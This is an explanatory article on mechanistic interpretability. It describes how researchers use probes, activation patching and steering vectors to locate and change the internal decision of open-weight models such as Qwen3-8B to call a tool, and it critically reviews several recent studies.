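# Locating and steering internal decisions in open-weight language models

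## What an internal decision is and where in a model it can be found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Part of it concerns choices that a language model makes before it writes its first word. For example, a model with access to tools, such as a web search or a program that saves files, can respond to a request by answering in text or by writing a structured command that asks for a tool. Researchers try to find where the model's computation settles this choice, and to change the outcome by editing the model's internal state without changing the prompt.

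To record a network's state partway through a computation, overwrite that state and let the computation continue, researchers need a copy of the network on their own machines. A commercial service returns only text and perhaps a few probabilities, so researchers outside the companies that build the models can do this work only with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A typical example is Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 36 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen, 2025), and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it.

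### From the prompt to the first token of the answer

A token is the unit in which a language model receives and produces text. Qwen's documentation distinguishes regular tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from control tokens, which have a function, such as marking where a speaker's turn begins.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts like the following, which is several hundred tokens long. The prompt begins with a system text, which an ordinary user never sees. It describes one tool, write_file, which takes a file path and some content, and sets out the format the model must use to call it. The user's turn then asks the model to save the body of a function in the file solve.py, and explains that the function should check whether a typed string could be a given name with some keys held down too long. The prompt ends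 with a control token that opens the model's turn and an empty thinking section, which makes Qwen3 answer at once instead of writing out its reasoning first.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through the layers in order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as additions to a running sum. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result. In a simplified version of the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the rule for any one token is

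h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is what the attention block adds, and m(l) is what the feed-forward block adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A feed-forward block works on one token's state at a time. Only attention heads move information between tokens, copying it from the states of earlier tokens into the state of a later one. In a tool-call request, the verb ("save") is at the start of the user's turn and the answer begins after the end of the prompt, so attention heads must move any information the verb contributes to the last token.

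That last token is the prediction position, because its final hidden state yields the first token of the answer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the step as

logits = W · h(L) + b

where h(L) is the hidden state after the last layer, W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and b is a constant. (Many models, Qwen3 among them, also rescale the state just before this step.) The result for Qwen3-8B is a list of 151,669 raw scores, the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities, and if the model always takes the likeliest token, the highest logit wins. The model appends that token to the text and starts again.

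### Why researchers study tool calls

In Qwen3, a tool call opens with a dedicated token, while a text answer opens with an ordinary word. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, lists the tool-call token as number 151,657. A single pass through the network is therefore enough to tell whether the model will call a tool, by checking whether that token has the largest logit at the prediction position. Most behaviours are harder to measure. Flattery, for example, may show only over many sentences, which somebody has to grade. Mistral and Granite models open their tool calls with their own markers, so Gong and colleagues could score them in the same way as Qwen3.

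The score counts a model as not calling a tool if it writes a polite sentence before the call, though Qwen's documentation notes that a message with a tool call may also contain other text. The score is also unreliable when thinking is on, because the answer then opens with reasoning whether or not a call follows.

An agent's action also consists of more than its first token. The call decision is whether the model calls any tool or answers in text. The tool choice is which of the available tools it names. The arguments are the details it fills in, such as the file path. The application then runs the chosen function and returns the result to the model, as Qwen's *Function Calling* guide explains.

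Experiments can study these parts separately. In Gong and colleagues' coding prompts, Qwen3-8B has only one tool, so it doesn't have to choose between tools. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) begin the model's answer with the opening of a command, so the model only has to name one of several tools. They could often change which tool it named by editing a hidden state, but their attempts to control the value of an argument failed. Controlling one part of a call therefore doesn't guarantee control over another. Neither group's main experiments tested whether the resulting call was sensible.

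### Decisions and contrastive pairs

In this research, an internal decision is a hidden state that predicts the model's action and changes that action when altered. Experiments can test both conditions. The definition does not imply that the model deliberates or is aware.

To test either half of it, researchers need two runs that end in different actions but are otherwise as similar as possible. They get these from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ only in one change that flips the decision. Gong and colleagues ask the model to *write* a function in one prompt and to *discuss* it in the other, and keep the tool description, format instructions, file name and programming task identical. The model's first token is the call marker when the prompt says "write" and ordinary text when it says "discuss". For Qwen3-8B they built 500 such pairs from programming problems in Python, Java and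 C++, using five verbs that lead to a tool call (add, build, complete, save, write) and five that don't (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They used 300 pairs for the analysis and held back 200 for testing.

They also kept only the pairs on which the model behaved this way. The clean flip is therefore partly a result of selection, and it does not measure how often a single verb determines what the model does in ordinary use.

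The choice of prompt pair also limits what a search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with the same sentence about the Louvre reveals differences inside the model that concern the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation reveals differences that concern the language. The comparison cannot reveal anything the two prompts share. Since "write" and "discuss" prompts share the tool description and the call format, comparing them can show where the verb's effect goes, but not why the model leans towards calling a tool. To find that out, Gong and colleagues had to take the system text apart piece by piece.

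### Three claims about a layer

A claim that Qwen3-8B decides at layer 24 could mean that information about the decision is present there, that the state there affects the output, or that the decision forms there. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

Presence is the easiest to show, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from hidden states. At the position of the verb itself, a probe can distinguish "write" from "discuss" even before the first layer, because the two words have different input vectors. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) raise the general objection in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may hold some information by coincidence, without the model using it.

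*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between a model containing information and using it. Xun studied six models from Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from their training. At every model size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot on. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the direction the probe had learned. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the effect on the answer stayed within the range of random pushes of the same size. The push backfired in four others and helped in one. Xun deliberately used the simplest kind of push, at a single place in the network, so more elaborate interventions may succeed where this one failed.

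*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in small models that process strings of brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, how far apart brackets stood in the nesting tree, and which open bracket was the most recent. Erasing depth and distance from the hidden states hardly affected performance, whereas blocking attention to the most recent open bracket wrecked it. (Those are different kinds of intervention, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable.)

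Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from the states at an object's position, yet copying such a state from one image's run into another's changed the model's count. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those states did not change the model's count. The study covers only one small model and artificial images, but it shows that a weak probe result does not prove that a layer has no effect on the output.

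Activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another, is the standard test of whether a layer's state affects the output. With a pair of tool prompts, researchers copy the hidden state from the "write" run into the "discuss" run and check whether the model makes a tool call. At the last layer, the patch always succeeds in any transformer, because the logits depend only on the final state at the prediction position, and copying that state copies the first token of the answer. Meng and colleagues therefore call strong effects just before the prediction "unsurprising". Heimersheim and Nanda make the more general point that a state copied from a late layer carries the results of every earlier layer.

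Patching also measures an effect with the rest of the network in whatever state it happens to be. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, argue that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether the effect would hold if another component changed as well. They examined 185 runs on two Qwen models and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In 171 of them, the interaction they had predicted between two attention blocks was more than ten times as visible when they patched both blocks together. Single patches missed little, however, in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. When they tested that circuit directly, changing one attention head altered the effect of the next by only about 2.6% in the median run.

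The claim that a decision forms at a layer is the hardest to support, because it requires showing what that layer adds. Gong and colleagues found that copying the state at layer 24 produced a call on every held-out prompt of the "discuss" kind. But the gap between the paired states, measured along the direction that separates them at layer 24, stayed near zero through the first fifteen layers and rose steeply in layers 20 to 23. Layers are numbered from 0, and "layer 24" means the state entering that layer, which is the sum of everything that layers 0 to 23 have added. So researchers can copy the complete decision at layer 24, but most of it forms in the layers just before. The definition of a decision given above requires only presence and effect, so a state can meet it many layers after the decision formed.

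### Origins, and what might carry over to another model

Researchers developed these techniques a few years ago to study other questions. In 2020 Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. It separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, such as the aspirin patients take when a drug gives them headaches. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" moved a model's ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, and they measured how much of such shifts passed through each component. Two years later Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, added random noise to the name so that the model would tend to lose the answer "Seattle", and restored one hidden state at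 a time to see which brought the answer back. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues changed hidden states to steer a model's output. They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference, at a chosen layer and strength, while the model continued some other text. A vector for weddings, made in much the same way, steered GPT-2 XL to that topic in over 90% of completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it.

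When researchers apply these techniques to tool calls, they get a method, a layer and a steering direction, which is a vector they add to or subtract from hidden states to change what the model does. Any of the three might transfer to a new model. The method has the fewest requirements: downloadable weights, a recognisable call marker, and pairs of prompts that change whether the model produces that marker. Even so, Gong and colleagues had to choose verbs separately for each model.

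Layer numbers are hard to compare between models of different depths, so comparisons use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The relative depth of an intervention can still differ between models. Gong and colleagues intervened at layer 26 in Qwen3-4B and layer 24 in Qwen3-8B, although both models have 36 layers.

The direction is the most doubtful candidate. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore behave identically and still represent the call decision along unrelated directions. A vector copied from one into the other might then affect a different property, or have no particular effect.

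## Reading a coming decision from each layer with a probe

Researchers who want to know where a model settles on a tool call usually begin with probes, because training one requires only recorded hidden states and takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

### One probe per layer

The starting point is a few hundred prompts, some of which lead to a tool call and some of which don't. Researchers run each prompt through the model once and save the hidden state at the prediction position after every layer. (In models that reason in writing before they act, they can do this before the reasoning starts.) Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so each prompt yields 36 lists of 2,560 numbers. The researchers give a prompt the label y = 1 if the model called a tool and y = 0 if it didn't, and fit a separate logistic regression to each layer's states:

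p = σ(w · h(l) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state h(l), and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability of a call. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training prompts is as small as possible. This quantity is close to zero when p is close to the label, and very large when the probe is confident and wrong. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred prompts, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights, and they score the probe on prompts outside the training set.

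Plotting that held-out score against depth gives a curve. At the prediction position, the curve starts at chance because every prompt ends with the same control token, which makes the input vector there identical across prompts. Any information a probe reads at that position in later layers must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

Researchers often want to pick one layer from the curve. If they pick the one with the highest test score out of 36, that score will tend to be too high because it is partly due to luck. They can avoid this by splitting the prompts into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer, and one to score the chosen probe.

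Plain accuracy is also a misleading score when one label is rare. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 4,000 arithmetic problems, of which it needed a calculator for only 578. A classifier that always predicts "not needed" is right on 86% of the problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label, so this classifier scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%.

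Unlike both of these measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off for p. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with label 1 gets a higher p than a randomly chosen prompt with label 0, so guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two prompts that lead to calls, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that don't. The call has the higher p in five of the six possible pairs of a call and a non-call, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies one of the two calls and two of the three non-calls correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises the balanced accuracy to 83% but doesn't change the AUROC.

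Unlike probes, lenses don't need labelled prompts. They translate a hidden state directly into words the model might produce. The logit lens (2020) applies the model's own output step to a state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. It often fails early in the network. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in which it gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), approximates the effect of the skipped layers. For each layer, it averages over a thousand prompts how small changes to the state there affect the final states, then applies the resulting matrix before the output step. The results are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version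 covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Qwen3's tool-call marker is a single token, so the lens could in principle follow it from layer to layer. The Hugging Face page *jacobian lens* offers ready-fitted lenses for specific models.

### Needing a tool and calling one

What a probe learns depends on its labels. Researchers can label a prompt by whether the model called a tool or by whether it needed one to answer correctly, and the two labels often differ.

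Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to detect whether a model needs a tool for a task. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each with its own tools and one kind of task, such as arithmetic, looking up facts or tracing a program. The tasks range from sums like 20 + 20 to calculations with trillions and questions about invented places. In three environments, each task has three steps that build on one another. Six Qwen3 and Llama models first tried every task without tools, and Sun and colleagues labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. When the models had tools but no advice on when to use them, they called them too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools.

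The probes predicted need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model, on the 15 single-step environments, and 0.80 to 0.97 on the three multi-step ones. Each probe received the states of all layers at once, so these results can't be attributed to a particular layer. Sun and colleagues also trained probes on the middle layer alone and on the last layer alone. The two did about equally well (0.92 and 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, for example), but two layers per model are too few to show how AUROC changes from layer to layer.

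It is also unclear what the probes detect. Hard tasks in When2Tool tend to have longer numbers and longer programs, and Sun and colleagues say they haven't ruled out that the probes rely on these surface cues. Difficulty level alone can't explain the result, since the AUROC is still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty. But those tasks come from 15 environments, and a probe could score well just by learning which environments a model does poorly in. When Sun and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six sets of search questions without retraining it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, so some of the signal is general but some is probably specific to When2Tool.

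The probe is still useful. Sun and colleagues used it to choose an opening sentence for the model's answer, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, though Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by almost ten points. The experiment doesn't show that the models use the information the probe reads, because they receive the chosen sentence as text.

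Cheng and colleagues trained probes for both need and action, in two Qwen3 and two Llama models. The models had a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. To measure need, Cheng and colleagues had each model try every question ten times without tools, and counted a single failure as a need. They then compared need with what the model did when it had the tool:

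| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and on 31% of those where it didn't. Part of the mismatch comes from the strict label, which counts a problem as needing the calculator even if the model solves it without one in nine of ten attempts. Skipping the calculator on such a problem is not a serious mistake. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool drops from 32% to 26%.

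Cheng and colleagues fitted their probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The five-prompt example above would score 0.17 with the cut-off at 0.5 and 0.67 with it at 0.35. On arithmetic, the need probes scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers of most models. On TruthfulQA, they scored that high only in small regions, mostly near the end of the prompt in the Llama models. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a long sum looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little hint of whether the model can answer it. The action probes did well at almost every layer and token on both tasks.

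In the late layers at the prediction position, the weights of the need probe were almost at right angles to those of the action probe. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to this and call it a knowing-doing gap, meaning that the hidden state encodes the need for a tool but the model doesn't act on it. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. And if need and action barely correlate in the data, there is little reason to expect their probes to line up.

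Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions and found that in most mismatches the need probe was right and the model's action went the other way. This result is partly built into the method, because they trained the probe to predict need. The more accurate the probe is, the more of the mismatches must fall between its prediction and the model's action. Concluding that the model fails to act on information it has would require evidence that it uses that information at all, and they acknowledge that their evidence on need is only correlational.

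As a remedy, they forced a call whenever the probe predicted that one was needed and blocked it otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B this reduced the arithmetic mismatch on held-out problems from 38% to 15%, a real improvement given that blocking every call would have left it at about 41%. In Qwen3-8B the mismatch fell from 42% to 9%, but blocking every call would have achieved most of that drop, lowering it to about 14%, because this model rarely needs the calculator.

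### From "readable here" to "decided here"

Suppose a probe at layer 20 predicts a model's tool calls almost perfectly. It is tempting to conclude that the model decides at layer 20, but the conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The score reflects information in the hidden states, and not the flexibility of the probe.
2. The information concerns the model's choice, and not some feature of the prompt that usually goes with it.
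3. Later layers use the information to produce the call.
4. The choice was still open in the earlier layers.

Researchers can check for an overly flexible probe by shuffling the labels of the training prompts and training it again. Its held-out score should then fall to chance. Wu and colleagues did this with records of simulated airline customer service. Their probes used the hidden state just before the tool name to predict which of five to nine tools the model would call. Accuracy was 61 to 89% across five models, compared with 8 to 25% with shuffled labels and 18 to 42% with random numbers in place of the hidden states. The gap is wide, though the test sets were small, with 24 to 59 calls each.

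A control task, in which the labels are arbitrary but consistent, is a stricter check than shuffled labels, which follow no rule that a probe could learn and apply to new prompts. With the ten verbs that Gong and colleagues used, for instance, one could label every prompt containing "add", "explore", "save", "study" or "write" as 1 and all others as 0, whatever the model does in response. If a probe learns this division as easily as the real one, its success on the real one may come from recognising verbs. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report such a control.

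It is much harder to show that a probe reads the model's choice and not just the prompt. To examine this, Wu and colleagues built a simple readout of tool choice. They averaged the hidden states of a few example requests for each tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls, the last-layer readout found the correct tool for 53 to 82% of requests, depending on the model. A small text encoder, a program that turns sentences into vectors, found the correct tool for 81% when given only the user's request. On MetaTool, a benchmark where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder reached 75%, compared with 72% for the readout in Gemma 3 4B, 43% in Qwen3-4B and 77% in Llama 3.1 8B.

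A readout can find the right tool merely because the hidden state reflects what the request means. For example, a readout from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, found the correct tool for 75% of the benchmark's requests, while the model itself wrote the correct name for 3%.

To separate choice from meaning, Wu and colleagues ran each MetaTool request twice, with the ten tools listed in different orders. Reordering the tools changed the model's answer to some requests. In those cases, a readout that depended only on the meaning of the request and tools would match the two answers equally often. In Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer readout matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer under the other order 75 times, which passed a test they had fixed in advance. Llama 3.1 8B failed the test with 92 to 80, and Qwen3-4B with 76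 to 76.

Gemma's wrong calls support the same conclusion. The readout matched the tool that Gemma wrongly called in 156 of 274 cases, compared with 73 for the encoder. So Gemma's last layer contains something specific to its answer, though this could be an interpretation of the request that varies with the order of the tools, and not yet a choice.

The results from the middle layers matter more for locating a decision, and none of the three models passed there. Wu and colleagues then wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt before taking the reading. With this change, Qwen3-4B passed at layer 24, with 128 to 77, but Llama 3.1 8B still failed. The researchers devised this variant after seeing the first results, so it needs repeating on new data.

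Only an intervention can show that later layers use the information. Cheng and colleagues took questions where the model made an unneeded call or failed to make a needed one, and pushed the hidden states along the action probe's direction. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, pushing against a call stopped 94.5 to 100% of the unneeded calls. Pushing towards a call produced the missing call in at least 98% of cases, except in Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, where the rate was 66%. They chose the strength of the pushes after trying several, and they report no comparison with random pushes of the same size. A strong random push might well suppress calls by garbling the output, but it is unlikely to produce them this reliably.

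They didn't steer along the need direction because they reasoned that a model's internal sense of need has no visible output to score. But they could have measured how often the model made a call. If adding the need direction produced more calls, that would be evidence that the call decision depends on need. If it made no difference, even at strengths where the action direction works, that would support the knowing-doing gap much more directly than the current evidence does.

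Probes are least useful for showing that the choice was still open in earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama-3.1-70B, using all 80 layers and the last five tokens of the question. The action probe scored above 0.4 at 99% of these positions on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA. The model can't have made its decision at all of them. In the early layers, the probes probably detect features of the problem, such as its length, that make the model more likely to choose a call much later. A rise in the curve at the prediction position shows when such features arrive there, which may be many layers before they affect the output. The layer with the highest probe score also isn't necessarily the one where steering works best.

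## Finding the deciding layer by swapping internal states between two runs

Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information that a probe finds in a hidden state.

### The procedure

For each contrastive pair, such as a "write" prompt and its "discuss" counterpart, the researchers do the following:

1. They run the model on the "write" prompt, which leads to a tool call, and store the hidden states at every layer.
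2. They run it on the "discuss" prompt, which leads to a text answer. When the computation reaches layer l, they overwrite the state at one position q with the stored state from the same layer and position.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and record whether the call marker now has the highest logit.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other layer and position they want to test.

In a simplified version of the notation that Gong and colleagues use, the states at layer l during a patched run are

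h̃(l, j) = h(l, j) from the "write" run, if j = q
h̃(l, j) = h(l, j) from the "discuss" run, if j ≠ q

where j runs over all the tokens of the prompt. The recovery rate r(l, q) is the number of patched runs that open with a call, divided by the number of pairs.

A full search of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers at two positions (the verb and the prediction position) with 200 pairs takes 36 × 2 × 200 = 14,400 patched runs. This is feasible because each run is a single pass that yields one token. Runs at the prediction position can take even less compute. No other token can attend to the last one, so the swap leaves the states at all other positions unchanged and only one token needs recomputing. Testing every position of a 300-token prompt would take more than two million runs, so researchers usually pick a few positions in advance.

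Researchers can also copy in the opposite direction, from the "discuss" run into the "write" run, and check whether the call disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this is a different test. Copying the calling state into the "discuss" run shows whether that state is sufficient to produce the call, while overwriting it in the "write" run shows whether it is necessary. Suppose a late component triggers the call only if two earlier components, A and B, are both active. Copying only A's output into the "discuss" run does nothing because B is still inactive there, but overwriting either one's output in the "write" run stops the call. If A or B alone is enough, copying either output into the "discuss" run produces the call, and overwriting only one in the "write" run has no effect. Searching in one direction can therefore miss components that the other would find.

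For whole hidden states, putting the "discuss" state into the "write" run at one position is exactly the same as putting the "write" states into the "discuss" run at every *other* position. The reverse test therefore shows whether the rest of the prompt can produce the call without the "write" state at that position.

### The search in Qwen3-8B

Gong and colleagues took the programming problems for their 500 pairs from four public collections (APPS, CodeContests, HumanEval and MBPP). The 300 training pairs came mostly from APPS (64%), while the 200 held-out pairs came mostly from CodeContests (68%). The verb "inspect" also appears 6 times in the training set and 40 times in the held-out set. These differences make the held-out pairs a somewhat harder test of anything fitted on the training pairs, such as the steering vector the researchers later built at layer 24. They ran the layer search,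 which involves no fitting, on the held-out pairs.

In the early layers, the swap worked at the verb's position. Deeper in the network the effect moved to the prediction position, and copying the state that enters layer 24 there produced a call on all 200 "discuss" prompts. (The same search in six other models reached between 93.5 and 100%.)

In those patched runs, every other token, including the verb, keeps its state from the "discuss" run. Layers 24 to 35 can still read those tokens through attention, but this doesn't restore the text answer. So by layer 24, the last token's state is enough to determine the first token of the answer, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

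Starting at layer 1, a probe at the prediction position can distinguish the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.9. Information about the verb therefore reaches the last token long before the layer at which copying that token's state reliably produces a call.

The boundary at layer 24 is gradual, however. When Gong and colleagues also added the average difference between paired states at layer 22, the model made calls on 82% of "discuss" prompts. At layer 23, it made calls on all of them. Subtracting the difference from "write" prompts left 12% of the calls in place at layer 23 and none at layer 24. They chose layer 24 because it was the earliest of the four layers they compared where both adding and subtracting worked completely.

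### Why full recovery does not show where a decision forms

The experimental setup determines both ends of each recovery curve. At the input to the first layer, copying the verb's state is the same as replacing "discuss" with "write", so recovery is 100% on pairs that researchers selected for this flip. Recovery at the prediction position is 0%, because both prompts have the same token there. After the last layer the two figures are reversed, because only the state at the prediction position still affects the next token.

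These end points would be the same in any transformer, whether it made the decision at layer 5 or layer 30. Between them, the experiment can show where swapping the verb's state stops changing the prediction, where swapping the state at the prediction position starts to change it, and whether there are layers where neither swap is enough by itself. Such a gap would suggest that the information is spread over several tokens or is passing through one that the search didn't cover.

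The layer with the largest effect therefore tends to be near the end of the network. In a simple version of this test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last token's state for "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with the one from "Hello, how are you today?" and measured the change in the logit of the model's top token. In 11 of 12 instruction-tuned models, the largest change came at a relative depth of 89% or more.

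Their more detailed experiment has the opposite problem, a nearly perfect result at the very first layer. They took 16 pairs of equally long requests for different tools and swapped the output of a single attention or feed-forward block, either at all the request tokens that differed or at the last token. They scored the share of the gap between the two tools' first-token logits that each swap restored:

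| Model | Layer | Request tokens, attention | Request tokens, feed-forward | Last token, attention | Last token, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 (last) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
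| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.24 |

A high score alone does not locate a decision. Swapping the first layer's output in Qwen3-4B at every token where the two requests differ gives a high score, but Wu and colleagues reject the conclusion that the model chooses its tool in that layer. The swap nearly replaces one request with the other, so the score shows only that the request determines the tool. The two scores of 0.99 also can't be shares of a common total, since they add up to almost twice the gap.

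The score of 0.41 at layer 24 is less than half as high but says more, because it comes from a token that is identical in both prompts. (The negative scores in the last layer have a mundane cause. The last feed-forward block lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead. Copied into the other run, its output lowers a tool that is already behind, which widens the gap.)

Even the 0.41 doesn't show that the attention block at layer 24 makes the choice. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues swapped the last token's entire state. In Qwen3-4B, swapping it just before layer 24 restored 69% of the gap, and swapping it just after restored 70%. If the attention block were bringing in new information from the request, swapping after the layer should work much better than swapping before it. The block's output seems to depend mostly on what the last token's state already contains. The block may use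 the tool list, which is the same in both prompts, to look up the name of a tool the model already favours.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally in *Weight Patching* (2026) that a component can look critical under activation patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. To get closer to the source, they keep the prompt fixed and copy weights instead of states, from a model trained to follow instructions into its base version. They traced instruction following from candidate sources in shallow layers, through attention heads in the middle layers that collect the signal, to later components that carry out the instruction. The method requires two versions of a model with the same architecture and can find only what differs between them. No one has published a comparable analysis of tool calls in Qwen3-8B.

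The whole-state swaps also show what can be missed with a yes-or-no score. In Qwen3-8B, they restored 7% of the gap between two tools after layer 19, 23% after layer 21, 78% after layer 23 (which Gong and colleagues call layer 24) and 89% after layer 28. Suppose one tool leads by 10 logits in the first run and trails by 10 in the second. Restoring 78% of that difference turns a lead of 10 into a deficit of 5.6, so the model switches tools even though the original request still has some influence. A recovery rate would count this as a complete success. The two groups studied different decisions, so the 78% doesn't carry over to the call decision, but the verb could still have some influence there despite a 100% recovery rate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for exploratory searches because, with a yes-or-no score, a component that happens to push the total over the threshold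 looks like the only one that matters.

Two other studies show why it is important to examine positions separately. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Copying the states of all positions at once gave about 100% recovery at every layer, which the paper describes as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But this swap would succeed however the model computed its answer, because later layers receive only the copied states. The researchers also copied one block of the table at a time. Copying the states at the altered input had the strongest effect in layers 0 to 4, while recovery from copying the position where the model writes its prediction rose from almost nothing to about 100% by layer 17.

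In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching StableLM-2 1.6B gave full recovery or more at every layer, including the earliest, so the results can't identify the deciding layer.

### Objections and replies

Gong and colleagues kept only the pairs of prompts on which the verb flipped the decision, so their 100% applies only to such prompts. The verb's effect also depends on the tool. In a separate test, the verb "review" led to a call in 4% of prompts with write_file and in all of them with a tool for submitting reviews. The causal result still holds for the prompts they kept, because each patched run differs from its baseline only in the swapped state, but the selection limits how far the result generalises. The researchers acknowledge this limit for their analysis of how the decision forms, and they tested the vector from layer 24 on requests without such verbs.

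**Other layers may compensate.** When researchers disable an attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. This can make a component look less important than it is.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the tests can disagree even without backups. In its simplified model, several components add to a score that decides the outcome. Copying component i from run A into run B changes the score to

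s(B) + β(i) · [α(i, A) − α(i, B)]

where α(i, A) and α(i, B) are the component's activity in the two runs and β(i) is its weight. The effect of the copy depends on the difference between the runs, while the effect of removing a component depends on its activity in one run.

For example, suppose a model calls a tool whenever the score is above zero, and three components each contribute +3 in the "write" run and −1 in the "discuss" run. Copying any one of them from the "write" run into the "discuss" run raises the score from −3 to +1, so the model calls the tool. Removing any one from the "write" run lowers the score from 9 to 6, so the model still calls it, which shows that each component is sufficient for the call but not necessary.

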